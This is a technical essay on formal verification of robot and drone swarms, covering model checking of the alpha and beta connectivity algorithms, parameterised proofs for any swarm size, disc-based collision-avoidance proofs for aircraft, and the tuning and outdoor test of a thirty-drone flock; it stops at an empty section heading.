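The failure with three robots moving in step is short enough to follow by hand. Robots A and B are heading north in column 0, with B one row ahead. Robot C is beside A in column 1, heading south. Rows are numbered from 0 at the bottom to 4 at the top.

| Step | Row of A | Row of B | Row of C | What C does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Heads south, in contact with both |
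| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Leaves at the bottom, reappears at the top and has no neighbours |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Has turned round and is back where it started |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Follows the others north |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Follows |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Follows |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Follows |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Is in the same state as at step 2 |

C spends one step going away and one coming back, and in that time the others advance two rows. C is now two rows behind A, and the radio range is only one row. All three move at the same speed, so the gap never closes. A and B don't turn back because each still has the other as a neighbour, which satisfies the threshold. From step 7 the robots can repeat steps 2 to 7 forever, and C never has a neighbour again.

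This is the endless pursuit that Nembrini and Winfield warned about, and it starts because of a threshold that lets two robots ignore the loss of a third. Each robot follows its program exactly. The wrap-around isn't the cause, since C would also trail two rows behind A on an infinite plain.

Dixon and colleagues tried two remedies. They doubled the radio range to two cells, but the checker still found a run in which one robot trails behind the others. They then raised α to 2, so that each robot needed both others in range. The checker found another failure, in which all three robots travel in the same direction in search of the group and none ever has two neighbours. They also built a separate simulation without the small grid, and it produced the same kind of failure.

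The algorithm's designers already knew about this weakness. When a single radio link joins a robot or subgroup to the rest of the swarm, the robots at the two ends may have enough other neighbours to ignore the loss of that link. In Nembrini's later beta algorithm, robots therefore exchange lists of their neighbours. A robot that loses a neighbour counts how many of its remaining neighbours can still hear the lost robot, and turns back if too few can. In the run above, A would find that B had also lost C, so A would turn back.

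Simulated swarms stayed together under the beta algorithm when the threshold for turning back was two shared neighbours. But when Nembrini and Winfield ran it on up to seven real robots, the group typically broke up after about two minutes. They attribute this largely to interference between the robots' infrared collision sensors, which triggered needless avoiding turns.

### Which timing model to believe

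Whether two robots stay together depends entirely on the timing model. Suppose A and B are heading north in neighbouring columns, with B one row ahead. If they move in step, they stay in contact for ever. If they take turns, B may move first and get two rows ahead, out of range. On its turn, A finds no neighbours and turns back, although one more step north would have restored contact. B then turns back too, and both head south, always two or three rows apart, so they never regain contact.

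After looking at the failures, Dixon and colleagues concluded that the in-step model was the most realistic. They had expected fair asynchrony to be the best model, because real robots share no clock and their motors differ slightly. But under fair asynchrony, one robot can make hundreds of moves while another stands still, which real robots don't do. Even with strict turns, a robot has to wait for the others to move before it can react. Real robots travel at almost the same speed and check their radio contacts several times in the distance that one grid step represents, so two robots that lose contact turn back at nearly the same time.

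Choosing a model after seeing its verdicts is risky, because an engineer can keep changing the model until the unwelcome failures disappear. Here the choice has a physical justification, and the in-step model still exposed the algorithm's known flaw. But its "true" verdict for two robots covers only robots that react at exactly the same moment, and real robots have small delays.

In *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours of Swarm Navigation Algorithms*, Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2019) reject the in-step model for a different reason and leave it out of their results. When all robots move at the same moment, two that face each other in adjacent cells can swap places, which would require real robots to pass through each other.

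The objection is sound, and it applies to some of the failures that Dixon and colleagues published. Two robots swap cells in the first step of the run with the longer radio range, and two do in the fourth step of the run with α at 2. The separate simulation suggests that these failures are real anyway. The objection does not apply to the failure of A, B and C on the 5 by 5 grid, which contains no swap.

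The in-step model therefore includes impossible runs, which could make a "false" verdict wrong, and leaves out runs with small delays, which could make a "true" verdict wrong.

Much of the problem probably comes from the step size. On this grid, a single move is as long as the radio range, so one turn out of order can break contact. Real robots usually move a much shorter distance between decisions. Nembrini and Winfield's simulation also updated the robots in a random order and varied their clocks to avoid accidental synchrony, yet most of its 20-robot swarms stayed together. Swarms can evidently stay together when robots take turns if the steps are small. A grid with cells much smaller than the radio range would test this, but it would need many more states.

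Modelling choices other than timing can change the verdict too. Antuña and colleagues also wrote their own model of the alpha algorithm, with a more explicit treatment of collision avoidance. With strict turns and two robots on a 5 by 5 grid, it gave "true" where Dixon and colleagues had found "false". Antuña and colleagues believe their model is closer to the intention of the algorithm, but they leave open whether either model contains an error.

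### A divided swarm that meets its specification

Even with a perfect model, the requirement □◇ conᵢ would not guarantee that a swarm stays together. Suppose four robots start in a square on open ground. A and B head north side by side while C and D head south. Each robot always has a neighbour, so the requirement holds, but the swarm has split into two pairs that will never meet. Dixon and colleagues point out that their requirement permits this for swarms of four or more. This did not affect their results because they checked only two and three robots.

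An earlier attempt at a stronger requirement has the same gap. Winfield, Sa and colleagues proposed that, from some moment on, every robot should always have at least k neighbours. They acknowledged that a swarm could meet this requirement and still split into groups of k + 1 robots. The gap is also practical, since Winfield, Liu and colleagues state in *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots* that the alpha algorithm cannot prevent such splits.

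All these requirements count each robot's neighbours, whereas staying together is a collective property. To express it, define "whole" as follows:

whole = for every division of the robots into two non-empty groups, some robot in one group is in range of some robot in the other.

If the network has broken into separate parts, one of those parts and everything outside it form a division with no link across it, so the condition fails. If the condition holds, a chain of radio links joins every robot to every other. The stronger requirement is then

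□◇ whole.

The trouble starts at four robots because, when α is 1, conᵢ covers only the division between robot i and all the others. Any division of two or three robots leaves at least one robot alone, so a swarm of that size is connected if every robot has a neighbour at the same moment. Four robots can also divide into two pairs, in three ways, and conᵢ covers none of these. Twenty robots have 524,287 possible divisions, of which only 20 isolate a single robot. A program can start from one robot and follow the radio links to check whether it reaches every other, without listing the divisions.

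Requiring the swarm to be whole at every moment (□ whole) would be too strict for the alpha algorithm, which reacts only after a robot has lost contact. But □◇ whole is too lenient for most real missions, because it allows a break to last a year as long as it ends. Nembrini and Winfield's own definition of a coherent swarm sets a limit: any break in the network must last less than a fixed time C. In temporal logic, this becomes

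□ (¬whole → ◇<C whole),

where ¬ means "not" and ◇<C means "eventually, within less than time C". In their simulations, C was ten times the interval between radio checks. The deadline makes this a safety property.

Even a better requirement needs a suitable model. On a grid with wrapped edges, the pairs heading north and south would meet again on the far side, so their separation would be brief in the model even though real robots would never reunite.

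### Removing states that differ only in position

Antuña and colleagues' main contribution was a way to check larger grids. If every robot on a grid with wrapped edges moves three cells east, the distances between them stay the same, and so does everything they will do next. The same is true if the whole arrangement makes a quarter turn, since the rules treat all four directions alike. An 8 by 8 grid has 64 possible shifts and four rotations, so each arrangement has up to 256 equivalent versions, only one of which needs to be checked.

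They removed the duplicates by describing the swarm from the point of view of one robot. This reference robot is always in cell (0, 0), facing north, and the model records the others relative to it. When the reference robot moves north, the model moves all the others south. When it turns, the model rotates the others round it. This is a form of symmetry reduction. It differs from the method described earlier for identical drones, which ignores which drone is which.

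For three robots taking strict turns on an 8 by 8 grid, the number of possible states fell by a factor of 128, from about 403 million to 3.1 million. The factor would have been 256 without the extra two-valued variable that the new description needed. On a 6 by 6 grid, the time to check three robots fell from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes. The largest grid the checker could handle with three robots grew from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16. When Antuña and colleagues applied the method to Dixon and colleagues' model, the verdicts stayed the same, as expected if the removed states were true duplicates.

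Larger grids leave room for realistic distances, though they add nothing to a failure like that of A, B and C, which also occurs on every larger grid. A range of two cells needs a grid of at least 6 by 6, since on anything smaller every robot is always in range of every other. A 16 by 16 grid allows a range of up to seven cells, so a robot could take several small steps before losing contact.

The reduction in states depends on open, uniform space. A geofence would make some cells different from others, and a steady wind would do the same for directions. A model could record where the fence lies relative to the reference robot, but that would bring back most of the states the method removed.

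Symmetry reduction also helps much less with adding robots than with enlarging the grid. On a 6 by 6 grid, it divides the number of states by at most 144, while each additional robot multiplies that number by 288. With four robots, the check did not finish within the five-day limit. Antuña and colleagues then restricted the starting positions and found a failure with four robots, which refuted the requirement. If the restricted search had found no failure, the other starting positions would have remained unchecked, and so would every larger swarm, unless a separate proof covered any number of robots.

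## Proofs that hold for any number of drones

Verifying that a swarm of ten drones behaves correctly does not prove that a swarm of eleven will. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) gives the hypothetical example of a simple rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation but fails when one more joins. This could happen, for instance, if drones avoid one another by announcing their positions in a radio cycle with ten time slots. An eleventh drone would have to share a slot, and when two drones transmit at once, their neighbours may receive neither message. A model checker could search every run of the ten-drone swarm without finding this fault.

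A swarm's size also changes during a mission as drones break down or arrive late, so engineers would like to prove a property for every size at once. This is called parameterised verification, and the parameter is the number of drones.

### Why no program can settle every case

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every local rule and every property.

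*Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) sketches a proof that uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape divided into cells. The drones form a line, and each one stands for a cell. It stores the cell's symbol, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's internal state. A drone passes the head to its left or right neighbour by radio. If the machine halts, it has used a finite number of cells, N, so a swarm of N drones reaches the state "halted". If the machine never halts, no swarm of any size reaches that state.

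If "halted" counts as an unsafe state, a program that could determine whether any given local rule keeps swarms of every size safe could also determine whether any given Turing machine halts. Alan Turing proved that no program can do that.

The result does not rule out proofs about particular local rules, or methods that work on restricted classes of them. Esparza's construction needs drones that know their place in the line. If the drones are anonymous and every message reaches all of them, an algorithm can decide whether any drone ever enters an unsafe state, although in the worst case its running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, reports that liveness properties remain undecidable even for these drones.

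*Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that move between locations on a ring of any size. It shows that safety is decidable if the robots move in step, but undecidable in general if they move asynchronously.

### A landing pad for one drone

A cutoff is a swarm size such that, if all swarms up to that size meet the requirement, all larger ones do too. Once a cutoff is found, a few ordinary runs of a model checker are enough to determine whether the requirement holds for swarms of every size.

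Take a landing pad that at most one drone may occupy. For every two drones i and j, the requirement is

□ ¬(padᵢ ∧ padⱼ),

where ∧ means "and". All the drones start in the air, each is either hovering or on the pad, and they act one at a time. The local rule is to land only if no other drone is on the pad.

Suppose a swarm of fifty breaks the requirement, with drones 7 and 31 on the pad together. If we delete the other 48 drones from the record of that run, every move that drones 7 and 31 made is still legal, because removing drones can never make an empty pad occupied. This leaves a run of two drones with the same violation. So if two drones can never break the requirement, no larger swarm can either, and the cutoff is two. Two drones can't break it, because once one has landed, the rule keeps the other in the air.

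A different rule might let a drone land only while another is hovering to keep watch. With two drones, the requirement holds because after one lands, the other has no lookout and must stay up. With three drones, the first lands, then the second lands while the third watches, so two drones are on the pad and the requirement is violated. The deletion argument fails because the second drone could not have landed without the third. In general, the reduction breaks when a drone's move depends on another drone being present.

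For the lookout rule, it is possible to work backwards from the violation instead:

| Moment | On the pad | Hovering |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | At least 2 | Any number |
| Before the last landing | At least 1 | At least 2, one to land and one to watch |
| Before the landing before that | Any number | At least 3 |

Since every drone starts in the air, the violation needs at least three drones, and it can also occur in any larger swarm. This calculation covers every swarm size because adding a drone never removes a lookout. It would not work for the original rule, where an extra drone on the pad can block a landing.

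*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) presents a tool based on a backward search that needs no cutoff. In its example, an unknown number of robots attack a position guarded by a cannon, and each must pass through one of two waypoints. The cannon can block one waypoint with an electromagnetic pulse and fire at the other, where each blast destroys at least one robot. A lone attacker can't get through if the cannon is used well. Two robots that reach the open waypoint together may succeed, because a blast might hit only one.

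General cutoffs exist for both kinds of dependence. Bloem and colleagues report results from E. Allen Emerson and Vineet Kahlon for drones with Q possible states each. If the rules contain only "somebody" conditions, like the lookout rule, checking swarms of up to Q + 2 drones is enough. If they contain only "nobody else" conditions, and the starting state meets some restrictions, the cutoff is 2Q + 1. With two states, these formulas give four and five drones. That is more than the pad needs, because the cutoffs must also cover other properties.

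If the rules mix both kinds of condition, the problem is undecidable again. This is a serious limitation because a sensible landing rule would mix them, telling a drone to land if no drone is on the pad and at least one has confirmed that the pad is clear.

The example also assumes that a drone checks the pad and occupies it in a single step. If there is a radio delay between checking and landing, two drones can both find the pad empty and both land. Verifying the model with two drones would reveal this problem, but only if the model included the delay.

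Suppose drones interact in pairs, and the question is whether all of them can finish a task. If a swarm of ten can and a swarm of eleven can, then so can any swarm of 100 or more, because it can divide into groups of ten and eleven. A swarm of 137, for example, makes six groups of ten and seven of eleven. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols Is Easy* (Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin, 2020) builds on this observation by Horn and Sangnier. It proves that a computer can efficiently decide whether there is a size beyond which every swarm can finish. This shows only that a swarm can finish, which is much weaker than showing that it will. The argument also needs groups that ignore one another, which is hard for drones in shared airspace.

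### Emergence as a threshold

Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London began with a class of systems that have very small cutoffs, in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013). In these systems, identical robots either act alone or all perform the same action together, and the cutoff is the number of robots that the property mentions. They prove one direction by deleting the other robots, as in the landing-pad example, and the converse by letting extra robots copy an existing one.

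They tested this on robots that run along separate tracks with unreliable position sensors and must stop inside a target zone. The property was that a robot that has stopped knows that every other robot is in the zone. Because the property mentions two robots, the result of checking two also holds for every larger number, and that check took under 0.1 seconds. Checking larger groups directly took 18 seconds for 30 robots and 868 seconds for 60, and the check for 90 exceeded the one-hour limit.

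This method cannot handle a formation that breaks down at eleven drones, because in the systems it covers, a property that mentions two robots is either true at every size from two upwards or false at all of them. The 2015 model of Kouvaros and Lomuscio allows more interaction. The robots move in step on a square grid with wrapped edges, and each has a position and a finite memory. What a robot does next depends on its own state and action, the environment, and the set of actions that robots within range are performing. The set doesn't record how many robots are performing each action, so a robot can detect that some neighbour is turning but not how many are.

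They then define emergence by size. Write S(n) for the swarm with n robots. A property φ is emergent if there is a threshold t such that

S(n) satisfies φ for every n ≥ t.

Engineers can check whether a property meets this definition, but it differs from the usual meaning of "emergent" because it includes any property that holds at every swarm size, even one that a programmer wrote directly into each robot.

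In this model, either φ or its negation always has a threshold. An extra robot can start in the same cell as an existing one and copy all its moves without affecting the other robots, because the set of actions stays the same. A larger swarm can therefore do everything a smaller one can, and perhaps more. Since each robot has finitely many states, adding robots beyond a certain swarm size doesn't change whether φ holds.

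If a requirement that must hold on every run, such as "never two drones on the pad", fails at one swarm size, it therefore fails at all larger sizes. Only statements about what a swarm is able to do can become true as drones are added.

The procedure for finding a threshold has four steps:

1. Track the m robots that φ mentions individually. For all the others, record only which states contain at least one robot. The result is a finite model that covers every swarm size.
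2. List the runs of this model, and cut each one off when a loop has repeated often enough that φ cannot detect further repeats.
3. Count how many robots each run needs. If robots in one state move to two different states, for example, at least two robots must have been there.
4. Add m to the largest count to get t, and run an ordinary model checker on t robots. If φ holds, it holds for every larger swarm. If it fails, it fails for every larger swarm.

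Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to a simplified version of Nembrini's beta algorithm, on a 5 by 5 grid with a radio range of one cell. They checked whether every robot knows that it will eventually become permanently connected to all the others. The property fails at the threshold of 16 robots, so it also fails for every larger swarm.

This is weaker evidence against the beta algorithm than it seems. The ◇□ property requires a permanent connection, so a swarm that splits briefly every hour would fail it. More importantly, Kouvaros and Lomuscio set β, the number of shared neighbours below which a robot turns back, to 0 instead of the 2 that had worked in simulation. A count can't be below 0, so under the rule as they word it, no robot ever turns back for a lost neighbour. Unless their full encoding differs from that wording, the failure was to be expected.

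The model also has no collisions. The theorem covers every swarm of 16 or more robots, but a 5 by 5 grid has only 25 cells, so the model must let robots share cells. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had not yet implemented the procedure as a tool, so they reported no running time. In another paper from the same year, *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, they implemented a related method and tried it on the alpha algorithm.

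#### Chance and faults

Many local rules contain random turns. A model without probabilities allows every possible turn but ignores how likely each one is, so a single extremely unlucky run can refute a requirement. In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2018) added probabilities and a time limit. One can then ask, for example, whether every sufficiently large swarm has at least a 95% probability of covering an area within 50 steps. Lomuscio and Pirovano tested the method on a coverage algorithm modelled on ants. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, they found the problem undecidable for a different probabilistic logic and offered a procedure that cannot settle every case.

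Proofs for all sizes also cover some faults. If a drone fails completely, the swarm is one drone smaller, and the theorem still applies as long as the number of drones stays at or above the threshold. The theorem doesn't cover a drone that partly fails, because that drone no longer runs the shared program. The 2015 framework could represent such a drone as a second type of robot, but someone would first have to specify how it misbehaves.

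Recent work on proofs that hold for systems of any size deals mostly with computer networks. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (2026) addresses a common type of fault-tolerant protocol, which waits until a certain number of messages have arrived. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) extends the approach to programs that share counters. The limits found in the 1980s still apply. According to *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025), verification of such systems is out of reach for all but the simplest models. These methods could help to verify how drones agree on which one lands next, but not whether their flight paths stay apart.

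### Aircraft that can always circle

*Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers* (Loos, Renshaw and Platzer, 2013) proves that any number of aircraft can avoid collisions while flying realistic curves. Each aircraft decides locally. It flies at a constant speed v and can turn at up to Ω radians per second, so its tightest circle has radius r = v/Ω.

In the "Big Disc" controller, each aircraft has a disc of radius 2r around it, and any two discs must stay at least a distance p apart. In free flight, the disc moves with the aircraft. If the gap between two discs shrinks to p, both aircraft enter avoidance. Their discs freeze in place, and each aircraft circles inside its own disc, to the left or the right. An aircraft may resume free flight only when it is back at the centre of its disc.

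The proof rests on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no permitted action can make false. It has three parts:

- In free flight, the disc's centre is at the aircraft's position.
- The disc centres of any two aircraft i and j are at least 2rᵢ + 2rⱼ + p apart.
- If aircraft i turned as tightly as possible in its current direction, the centre of that circle would be within rᵢ of the disc's centre.

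The aircraft is exactly rᵢ from the centre of its tightest circle, so by the third part it is at most 2rᵢ from the centre of its disc, and therefore inside the disc. By the second part, any two aircraft are then at least p apart.

The number of aircraft doesn't matter because an avoidance manoeuvre never endangers other aircraft. Two frozen discs cannot approach each other, and an aircraft can stay inside its own for as long as necessary. An arriving third aircraft must freeze its disc when the gap reaches p, but it cannot force the other two to leave theirs. Aircraft may also join during an avoidance manoeuvre, a case that Platzer had described in *Quantified Differential Invariants* as "longstanding and essentially unsolved".

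The theorem prover KeYmaeraD checked the proof, guided by a 330-line script that the researchers wrote. The proof covers all speeds, turning limits and separations, with no time limit. The aircraft can use different steering software, because the model allows any steering within the turning limit that keeps the invariant true.

Big discs take up a lot of space. A drone that flies at 10 m/s and turns at up to one radian per second has an r of 10 metres. If p is 2 metres, disc centres must be 42 metres apart, and a square kilometre has room for about 650 such drones at one height. The "Small Discs" controller uses discs of radius r, with the aircraft on the edge instead of at the centre, which reduces the distance to 22 metres and raises the capacity to about 2,400. An aircraft can flip its disc to the other side to avoid a conflict, but two neighbours that flip at the same moment could create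 one. The model therefore allows only one flip at a time, so real drones would need a reliable way to take turns. Even small discs would be far too large for the Docklands show, where neighbours were 1.5 metres apart.

#### What the circles leave out

The aircraft in both controllers move in two dimensions, know one another's positions exactly and react instantly. The model assumes rather than proves that they react in time, because it stops the clock when two discs get too close and restarts it only after both aircraft have entered avoidance. Real drones flying towards each other at 10 m/s each would get 4 metres closer during a 0.2-second delay, which is twice the separation in the example. A larger p would compensate for a delay with a known maximum, but not for a lost message, because that delay has no maximum.

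Wind would break the assumption of constant speed over the ground. One lap of a circle with a 10-metre radius takes 6.3 seconds at 10 m/s, and in that time a wind of only 2 m/s would carry an uncorrected drone almost 13 metres. A quadcopter could brake and hover instead of circling. Its disc would then have to cover its stopping distance, and this would need a new proof.

The theorem also covers only safety, so aircraft that circle until their batteries run out still satisfy it. Loos and colleagues point out that Pallottino and colleagues had found statistical evidence in simulations that aircraft make progress under a closely related policy. This evidence is useful, but it is not a proof.

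Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method can check what a swarm will achieve, but the robots in their model have no speed or turning circle and can occupy the same spot. Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, object that such methods omit physical motion, which may produce unexpected group behaviour. Their own models include continuous change but only for a fixed number of robots, and in general the combined model grows exponentially as robots are added. Loos and colleagues' approach looks more promising for collision avoidance, because its discs could probably be enlarged to allow for bounded delays and position errors.

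Checks in flight cover only the drones that are present, so they don't have to hold for every possible swarm size. They still have a size limit, because each drone must finish its calculations in time. Phillips and colleagues estimate a theoretical maximum of 3,968 drones for their method, based on processor time alone.

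## Outdoor flocking by thirty drones, and the search for its failures

The disc controllers of Loos and colleagues keep aircraft apart by making them circle, which uses a lot of space and interrupts the journey, whereas a flock has to stay close together while it travels. In *Flocking for Multi-Agent Dynamic Systems* (2004; journal version 2006), Olfati-Saber turned Reynolds's three rules into equations for such a flock and proved a limit on how many of its members could collide. In 2018, a Budapest team reported flying thirty quadcopters outdoors on local rules without a collision, though it had no comparable proof. Other researchers have since built programs that search swarm software for failures, and have found dozens.

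### An energy that never rises

In Olfati-Saber's model, each drone is a point, and its program sets its acceleration directly. The acceleration is the sum of three terms:

- Spacing pushes the drone away from any neighbour nearer than a preferred distance d, and pulls it towards any neighbour between d and the radio range r.
- Alignment draws its velocity towards those of its neighbours.
- Navigation is −c₁(pᵢ − p₀) − c₂(vᵢ − v₀), where pᵢ and vᵢ are the drone's position and velocity, and p₀ and v₀ are those of an imaginary leader. Every drone's computer simulates the same leader, so no real drone has to lead.

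Navigation holds the flock together. In a simulation without it, 40 drones split into nine small flocks and three strays.

The proof assigns the swarm an energy,

H = V + c₁J + K.

K is half the sum of the drones' squared speeds, measured relative to the flock's average velocity. J is half the sum of the drones' squared distances from the flock's centre. V is the sum of a spacing energy over every pair of drones. A pair's energy is zero when the two drones are d apart and rises to a maximum, c*, when they are in the same place. It rises slightly as their separation grows from d to r, and stays constant beyond r.

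Alignment and the velocity part of navigation act like friction, so H can only fall or stay the same. The flock can therefore never reach a state that needs more energy than it had at the start. If H starts below c*, no two drones can ever meet. More generally, if

H at the start < (k + 1)c*,

then at most k pairs can collide, because k + 1 pairs in collision would need at least (k + 1)c* between them. When k is 1 or more, this argument limits only the collisions that happen at the same moment. Points in the model pass through each other and keep most of their energy, so another pair could collide later. When k is 0, it rules out collisions altogether.

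### When the guarantee runs out

The guarantee weakens quickly as the flock grows. Every out-of-range pair adds the same amount to V, and the number of such pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drones. With the settings of Olfati-Saber's simulations, c* is about 52, and each out-of-range pair adds about 0.74. A flat flock of n drones in perfect formation has at most 3n − 6 neighbouring pairs. Sixteen drones make 120 pairs, so at least 78 are out of range, and these alone add about 57, which exceeds c*. The no-collision guarantee therefore doesn't apply to sixteen drones, even if they start at rest in perfect formation. For 150 drones, the largest flock in the simulations, the theorem allows up to about 150 simultaneous collisions.

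This doesn't make collisions likely. Most of that energy belongs to pairs that are far apart, but the theorem counts it all the same.

One way round the problem is to make a collision require infinite energy. *Flocking Control of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents via Local Feedback* does this for neighbouring agents, but its guarantee against collisions covers the whole group only if every agent is a neighbour of every other. The method also requires a force that grows without limit as two agents approach each other. Olfati-Saber deliberately avoided such forces because no real vehicle can produce them.

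The theorem also assumes that each drone always knows the exact current position and velocity of every neighbour in range, and that it achieves any acceleration its program commands. That acceleration can be very large, because the navigation term grows with the distance from the imaginary leader. The theorem treats drones as points that collide only when they coincide, but real drones have width and would collide at a lower energy. It also assumes there are no obstacles. Olfati-Saber gives a separate rule for flying round them, but shows that the energy under this rule falls only if an extra condition holds, and drones that follow it can get stuck behind a wall.

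Even a small change to the equations can invalidate the energy argument. Dykhovychnyi and Panchenko (2023), in *Energy-efficient flocking with nonlinear navigational feedback*, let the navigation force vary with distance in other ways, partly to save propulsion energy. The swarm's energy then no longer falls in every case, so they had to prove in another way that the flock settles. A later study of the model, *Optimal flock formation induced by agent heterogeneity* (2025), finds that differences between members can improve flocking, although engineers usually give every drone the same settings.

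### Why delay makes a flock swing

Real drones receive information about their neighbours after a delay. *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) reports that flocking rules which are stable under ideal conditions tend to oscillate on real aircraft. The team's earlier flock of ten drones flew along swinging paths, and its rules did not work above 4 m/s.

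The cause can be seen with a single drone. Suppose it tries to hold a position by flying back at a speed of g times its error, but its measurement of that error is τ seconds old. When it reaches the right spot, it is still responding to the old error and flies past. By a standard result on delayed feedback, it overshoots once gτ exceeds about 0.37, and its swings grow once gτ exceeds about 1.57. With a one-second delay, a drone that corrects a one-metre error at 2 m/s never settles. If two drones both react to the distance between them, that distance changes twice as fast, so the limits halve. Noise makes this worse by repeatedly starting new swings.

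Vásárhelyi and colleagues therefore designed their rules around delay and limited acceleration. Each drone computes a desired velocity from these terms, with a cap on the total speed:

- Cruise keeps it moving at the flocking speed in its present direction.
- Repulsion adds a velocity of g(r₀ − r) away from any drone whose distance r is less than r₀.
- Alignment reduces differences in velocity that are too large for the distance.
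- Walls and obstacles act through imaginary drones at their nearest points, which fly away from the hazard. The real drone aligns its velocity with theirs.

There is no cohesion term. Virtual walls around the flying area keep the drones together instead.

The alignment term was the main innovation. It uses a braking curve, which gives the largest difference in velocity that two drones can still remove in the space they have left. If s is the distance to the point where their velocities should match, a is the preferred braking acceleration and g is a gain, the limit is

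D(s) = gs, when s is at most a/g²,

D(s) = √(2as − a²/g²), when s is larger.

With a at 2 m/s² and g at 1 per second, the limit is 2 m/s at 2 metres, 6 m/s at 10 metres and 10 m/s at 26 metres. Two drones with 10 metres left and a difference of 8 m/s exceed the limit by 2 m/s, and alignment acts on that excess. Fast drones therefore start braking much further apart than slow ones. A small fixed difference is always allowed, which helps the flock turn.

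### Tuning eleven numbers

The rules have 11 adjustable parameters, such as the repulsion distance and the strength of alignment. These parameters affect one another, so setting them by hand would take too long. Vásárhelyi and colleagues chose the values with an evolutionary search, which tries many sets of values, scores them and generates new sets around the best ones.

Each trial was a ten-minute simulated flight of 100 drones in a square 250 metres wide. The simulator included a one-second radio delay, errors in position and velocity, random disturbances such as wind, and a limit on acceleration. The team exaggerated the errors so that the real flights would be easier. One search ran 150 generations of 100 trials, about 104 days of simulated flight, and took two to six days on a supercomputer.

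The fitness score multiplied six numbers between 0 and 1. They measured:

- how rarely drones came too close to each other
- how well they stayed inside the walls
- how closely their directions agreed
- how near they were to the intended speed
- how large the connected groups were
- how few drones had lost contact with all the others

Because the score is a product, a total failure on any one measure brings it to zero. A single collision, however, costs very little. The collision number is

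(t/(φ + t))²,

where φ is the proportion of time, averaged over all pairs, that two drones spend within 3 metres of each other, and the tolerance t is 0.00003. In a ten-minute flight of 100 drones, one pair within 3 metres for one second lowers the score by about 2%. Raising the agreement in direction from 0.90 to 0.92 would make up for it. The specification □ (d ≥ 3 m) would reject that flight outright.

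Vásárhelyi and colleagues knew about this trade-off. With a much steeper penalty, the search could not rank bad settings against each other, and so could not move towards good ones. They also noticed that the search favoured dense flocks, since tightly packed drones stay connected and agree in direction, and that this density left less margin against collisions.

The search also produced a gentle repulsion that begins far away rather than a strong one at close range, which the team had not expected. The delay calculation probably explains this, because a gentle repulsion has a small g.

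| Flocking speed | Score of the best trial | Average over repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 6 m/s | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 8 m/s | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 16 m/s | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 32 m/s | 0.89 | 0.63 |

The two fastest flocks had larger areas and longer radio ranges, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the rest. At 4 to 8 m/s, the best trials had no collisions, but occasional collisions appeared when the team ran the same settings another 100 times at each speed. Some drop in the score is normal, because the best of 15,000 noisy trials owes its score partly to luck. At 32 m/s, runs averaged 3.5 collisions. These disappeared when the delay was below one second and the radio range was above 240 metres.

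### Thirty drones in the air

The team adjusted the best-scoring settings by hand before flying. It strengthened repulsion and alignment, accepting a sparser and more sluggish flock, and made the walls act more gently from further away. The conditions were very different from those of Olfati-Saber's theorem.

| | Olfati-Saber's theorem | The 2018 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Exact | Satellite positions with errors of 2–3 m |
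| Messages | Instant and never lost | 40–80% arrived from nearby drones, with gaps of around a second |
| Acceleration | Unlimited | Limited by the aircraft |
| Space | Open | A square 200–260 m wide with virtual walls, sometimes with obstacles |

All thirty drones flew at the same altitude, so none could avoid another by climbing. They flew at 4, 6 and 8 m/s for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. No drone hit another drone, a wall or an obstacle. On average, a drone's nearest neighbour was 12 to 30 metres away, and the smallest distances were about 5 to 15 metres. Each position can be 3 metres out, so a recorded gap of 5 metres is not a large margin, although receivers close together usually share part of their error.

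In the empty square, the flock usually settled into circling or flying back and forth along a diagonal. Neither pattern was in any drone's program. When the team added obstacles, the flock split around them and its path became irregular, but the smallest distances stayed about the same.

These results are impressive for 2018, when other outdoor swarms either followed scripts, had about ten drones at most, or separated their aircraft by altitude. But tuning and test flights show only how a swarm performs under the conditions tried. Even under those conditions, an hour without a collision is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three collisions an hour. Vásárhelyi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous analysis of stability. They also warn that each new type of aircraft needs its own tuning, and that in very large flocks the drones behind could push those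 in front dangerously close together at a wall.

Flocking is also a fairly easy test of collision avoidance, because all the drones are meant to fly the same way. In *Coordinated dense aerial traffic with self-driving drones*, Balázs and Vásárhelyi (2018) studied drones with separate destinations, and they consider smooth traffic much more complicated than flocking. A flock may therefore pass its tests without having encountered many crossing paths.

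Later researchers have tried to improve the tuning. *Drone Flocking Optimization using NSGA-II and Principal Component Analysis* (2022) optimises several objectives separately instead of multiplying them into one score. Such methods return a range of trade-offs, so an engineer could discard every setting that led to a collision in simulation and choose among the rest. The remaining settings would still be known to avoid collisions only in the flights that were simulated.

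### How one drone's trouble reaches another

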